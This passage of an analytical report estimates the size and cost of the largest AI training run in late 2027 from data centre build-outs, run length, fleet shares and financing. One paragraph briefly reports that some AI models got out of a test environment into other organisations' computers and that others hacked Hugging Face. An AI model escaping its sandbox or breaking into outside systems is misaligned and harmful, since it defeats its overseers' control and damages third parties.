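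Projections for Microsoft's Wisconsin site have changed substantially, mostly for the later buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* reported that Microsoft said the site would open in early 2026, and the first building came into operation on 16 April. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027.

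Microsoft has since replaced the original design for the northern part of the site with nine new buildings, which were at the grading stage in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects only the first two buildings by the end of 2027. They would have 737 megawatts of IT power. With cooling and losses, the total would be roughly a gigawatt, less than a third of the earlier projection. The expected final cost has also dropped, from more than $100 billion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* to $86 billion.

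By contrast, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the completion of that site in mid-June 2026, the date Epoch AI had been expecting.

Meta put many of the chips for its Prometheus data centre in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. In August 2026, several sets of tents were finished but their gas power plants were not yet running. Infrared drone images from that month showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four of the six tents at the southern plant. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that both plants were fully operating by the end of November.

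Hyperion may have slipped by more than a year. In 2025, ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* said the first 1.5 gigawatts were expected in 2026. Meta intends the site to reach 5 gigawatts eventually, but Epoch AI has found no firm evidence of that much capacity at the present location. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the cost of the full project at more than $200 billion, or about $40 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's standard figure.

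Epoch AI's own short-range forecasts have a mixed record. The June 2026 chart makes it possible to compare what it expected with its later estimates:

| Site | Expected in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July 2026 | reached in mid-June |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November 2026 | reached on 1 November |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by 21 June 2026 | reached on 19 October |
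| Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October 2026 | 0.99 million in July 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by 15 November 2026 | below 0.77 million at the end of November |

The entry for Cedar Rapids is based on its absence from Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites, the last of which had 769,000 H100-equivalents. Three of the five sites fell behind forecasts made no more than six months ahead. The dates for Abilene and New Carlisle are inferred from the pace of earlier buildings, so the true record could be better or worse.

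The additions due at Colossus 2 and Fairwater Wisconsin in late February 2027 could slip by almost seven months and still be in time for a 100-day run that finishes that year. A nine-month delay, like the one at Prometheus, would make them too late. The July stage at Prometheus could slip by only about ten weeks.

### How long a run can usefully last

All the costs so far assume a 100-day training run, but runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

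The growth in training time can't continue for long. If the release date is fixed, each extra month of training means starting a month earlier, with older chips and less efficient methods. At some point, a developer gains more by waiting for better chips and methods than by training for another month.

A simple model gives the best length. If progress raises the useful work per dollar of chip time at a steady rate g, then starting T years before the release gives a result proportional to

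T × e^(−gT)

The first factor is the time spent computing, and the second is the penalty for starting early. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year better algorithms make training three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

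Epoch AI's estimate of the limit on training time ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The formula gives a limit of less than six months if progress is sixfold a year, the upper end of the assumed range, and about a year if it is twofold. If training times keep growing 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

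A run stops benefiting from extra time at nine months, and a developer that watches its spending would stop sooner. By the same formula, a 100-day run achieves 71% of the best possible result with 38% of the chip time, and a six-month run achieves 94%. The last few months therefore add little for what they cost, which is a good reason to treat nine months as an upper bound rather than a forecast.

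At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a run on 700,000 of them would cost $8.8 billion if it lasted 8.6 months, the upper bound on its length, and $3.4 billion if it lasted 100 days. A billion-dollar run lasting 8.6 months would need only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Using all of Colossus 2 for that long, at its planned 2027 size, would cost the owner about $9.3 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster or spread a run over several sites. Developers can also add chips to a run that has already begun, but an 8.6-month run that finishes by the end of 2027 has to start by mid-April, and most of its chips would have to come from sites that were already operating in late 2026.

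## How much of that capacity a single run would use

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about a quarter of the computing capacity its Abilene site now has. The run used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to at least 253,000 H100s, and the finished site holds the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s.

Astra used a much smaller share of OpenAI's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Astra's chips would have been 15% of that, or about 7% if OpenAI's capacity had doubled by mid-2026, as its recent fourfold annual growth would imply. GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was 10 to 26% of the roughly 386,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

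A run that used the same shares of a 2027 fleet would be very large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity. If that means 12 gigawatts by December, with a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt (slightly better than OpenAI's 2025 average), the company would have about 9 million H100-equivalents in early autumn, when a run due by the end of the year would be under way. A run using 7 to 15% of them would use 630,000 to 1.35 million.

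### Other uses for the same chips

Developers have to order capacity before they know how much their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Anthropic ordered too little, and by April 2026 its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

In a shortage like that, the rental price understates what a training run costs the company. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that Anthropic earned $6.84 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the chips for a $2 billion run could have brought in almost $14 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because new customers would probably pay less than existing ones and resellers take a cut, but even a fraction of $14 billion is a strong reason to choose a smaller run.

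Weak demand might instead lead to a bigger run. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express (2026), and many of them can cut back at any time. If they did, Anthropic would still owe most of the money for its chips and could use the idle ones for training.

Experiments use most of the computing capacity left after serving customers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, or two thirds, going to training. That would be a larger share than in 2025, when Epoch AI thinks research and serving each used about half of OpenAI's computing. But a larger research budget would not necessarily mean a larger final run. Final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that share has probably fallen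 since.

A very large model is also expensive to run for customers. By a common rule of thumb, a developer with ten times as much training compute should increase both parameters and data by a factor of about 3.2. Every token the model produces then takes about 3.2 times as many operations. If the model no longer fits in the memory of one group of tightly linked chips, data has to cross slower connections for each token. Answers then take longer, which also slows reinforcement learning.

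Customers care about this cost. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer can keep a model cheap to run by training a smaller one on more data, but beyond some point the extra data adds little and the money is better spent on something else.

### Reasons to wait

At the pace of progress that Epoch AI assumes, a training run that costs $2 billion now would cost $1.4 billion in three months and $1 billion in six. Waiting lowers spending only if the developer is aiming for a particular level of performance. A developer that wants the best possible model will wait, spend the $2 billion anyway and train a better one.

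Developers have also delayed training for safety and security reasons. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed pre-training a new frontier base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's parameters, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also paused some riskier reinforcement learning tasks after four of its models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

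A month's delay costs little if the chips can be used for other work, and in 2026 there was plenty of it. Leaving 700,000 H100-equivalents idle for 30 days, at $1.20 an hour each, would cost about $600 million.

The lost time matters more than the money for a forecast of late 2027. A 100-day run that starts in early September finishes in mid-December, and a month's delay would push the finish into 2028. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors, so it has good reason to keep them short. Nothing in the filing suggests that the delay will make the new model smaller.

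### What could make a run larger

Reinforcement learning could multiply the cost of a run without any increase in pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 200,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilisation, which takes 480 million chip-hours. It then uses the same number of FLOP for reinforcement learning, but at 10% utilisation, which takes another 1.92 billion chip-hours. At $1.20 an hour, the whole run costs $2.9 billion, compared with about $580 million for pre-training alone.

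That example may be too pessimistic about utilisation, and no leading developer publishes how it divides a run between the two phases. Still, it shows that a multibillion-dollar run in 2027 need not produce an enormous model. The objection about serving costs applies mainly to spending on a larger pre-training run.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several data centres than pre-training. Copies of the model can generate attempts at any site, as long as each site regularly receives the updated parameters. In pre-training, the chips have to combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, two sites would have to exchange about 2 terabytes each time. This would take 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second, so the exchanges alone would take 18 days over 100,000 steps. Developers can shorten the delay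 by using faster links or by letting the chips compute during the exchange. They can also combine results less often, but the model may then learn less well.

Anthropic has a particular reason to solve this problem because much of its new capacity is spread across separate sites. It has begun considering sites as small as 50 megawatts, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The five sites that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for it range from 168 to 430 megawatts of IT power. With the computing power per megawatt of Blackwell servers, each would hold between 200,000 and 520,000 H100-equivalents, and all five together would hold about 1.7 million. No single one of these sites could host a run on 700,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle could, but Anthropic would have to move nearly all its other work elsewhere.

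The effect of competition is harder to quantify. Anthropic told investors that staying at the frontier depends heavily on securing enough compute, and a rival's larger model would put pressure on it to respond. But Anthropic also competes for customers, and serving them takes the same chips. Customer demand can be a strong reason not to use chips for training. SpaceX owns the largest site, Colossus 2, and has rented part of its capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A run on the whole site in 2027 would require SpaceX to take those chips back, or Anthropic to rent the rest and stop using any of the site to serve customers.

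### Whether money would set the limit

The roughly $800 billion that headlines report for Anthropic's computing agreements includes both fixed obligations and spending that may never happen. The table groups the amounts in Tom's Hardware's list by how firmly Anthropic is committed to each.

| Terms | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, unless the supplier defaults or fails to deliver | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $431 billion |
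| Binding, but dependent on delivery or other conditions | Nscale, Lambda, AMD | about $106 billion |
| Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX's AI division | up to $120.5 billion |
| Estimate for chips due in 2028 to 2031 | Google and other suppliers of its TPUs | $125–150 billion |
| Total | | $782–807 billion |

A little over half of the total is therefore fixed. Other tallies differ because Anthropic kept signing deals and reporters counted different things. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described a confidential draft prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. By November, The Indian Express was citing $895.4 billion of commitments through 2045 that the company largely can't cancel.

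Most of that money falls due long after 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, expects to spend part of the committed money by the end of 2030 and substantially all the rest between 2031 and 2045. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

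These obligations could threaten Anthropic if its revenue stopped growing, but until then they don't make a large run less likely. Anthropic owes the fixed part however it uses the chips, so using them for a training run adds almost nothing to its cash spending. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

Lenders have helped pay for Anthropic's hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. The other $15.2 billion pays for the buildings at the five Fluidstack sites.

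The interest rates give some idea of how risky lenders think this is. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75%. Lenders without Broadcom's protection put up $4.5 billion at 8.5%, and they are repaid only after the others.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case study supports this for Anthropic in 2026, but the loans relied heavily on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt depended directly on Anthropic and the resale value of its hardware. If the guarantors became less willing to take on risk, the next $50 billion could be much harder to raise.

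The guarantors' industry has begun to spend more on capital projects than it generates in cash from operations. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, adds up the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, while their cash from operations rose 29% to $542.9 billion. This was the first time capital spending exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter.

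In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow at about this time, since spending had been growing by around 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If both kept to those rates, the companies would have to find about $280 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders in the first nine months of 2027, before paying any dividends. They are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of hardware over several years, and they could slow their spending. Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its operating cash flow by June, and in the third quarter Amazon's was almost 80% higher than its operating cash flow.

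OpenAI has less money to spend than these companies, but probably enough for 2027. From 2026 to 2030, it expects to spend $856 billion on computing and burn $278 billion in cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Its financial model projects that the $122 billion it raised in March will last until 2028. That fits later figures from The Information, which put its cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, or $85 billion in total.

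A financial shock would have most of its effect after 2027. Any site hosting a record run that year has to be working by about September, so its owners have already paid for much of it or arranged the loans. In the TPU deal, for example, lenders have committed the full amount and expect to pay out $24 billion of it by summer 2027.

The supply of chips also leaves room for growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, their share will reach 27 to 36% by the end of 2027. After that, they could keep outgrowing the industry for only a few more years.

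### Three cases for late 2027

The three cases below are this report's own calculations from the inputs above, not published forecasts. Each covers the largest final training run that any developer completes in late 2027, including reinforcement learning, with compute priced at a rental rate per H100-equivalent-hour.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 700,000 | 1.3 million |
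| Days | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| Price per hour | $1.00 | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| H100-equivalent-hours | 540 million | 1.68 billion | 3.74 billion |
| Cost | $0.54 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| FLOP at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |

The multiplications are:

- Low: 250,000 × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.00 = $0.54 billion
- Middle: 700,000 × 100 days × 24 hours × $1.20 = $2.02 billion
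- High: 1,300,000 × 120 days × 24 hours × $2.00 = $7.49 billion

In the low case, the largest run is no bigger than GPT-6 Astra's. Developers would put their new capacity into experiments and serving customers, and improve their models mainly through better methods. OpenAI did something similar when it used less computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A repeat is less likely in 2027, because the chip shortage that held OpenAI back in 2025 was far more severe relative to the size of run it wanted.

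In the middle case, the largest run uses about 7 to 8% of the 9 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI is assumed to have in early autumn, near the lower end of Astra's possible share. The run would need about 70% of Abilene's capacity or 40% of Colossus 2's. The price corresponds to about $3 per hour for a Blackwell chip, the middle of the range Infobae used for Astra.

The high case needs about 14% of OpenAI's assumed capacity. Only Colossus 2 could host the run at a single site, so most developers would have to link several sites. The hourly price it assumes looks extreme next to those in the other cases, but Anthropic may already be paying more. At full delivery, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month. Even if that bought all of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, Anthropic would be paying about $2.40 per H100-equivalent per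 hour. The right to cancel at short notice probably explains some of the premium, and a developer planning a run a year ahead should be able to find cheaper capacity.

All three costs can be checked against Anthropic's compute spending, which reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company aims to double its power capacity in 2027. If its spending also doubles, to $80 billion, and two thirds goes on research and internal use, that portion would be about $53 billion. Final runs would account for $5.1 billion of it at OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6%, or $12 billion at MiniMax's share of 22.6%. A $2 billion run is well below the lower figure. The $7.5 billion run in the high case exceeds it, and would require a developer to spend about 14% of its research and internal compute budget on the final run.

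The FLOP figures are less certain than the costs, especially if reinforcement learning takes up much of the run. In the middle case, if half the chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would fall from 2.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the same cost.

Rental prices could also change before the run starts. They rose for most of 2026, but by December The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rates. At $0.80 an hour, roughly what a Blackwell chip costs its owner, the middle case would cost $1.3 billion.
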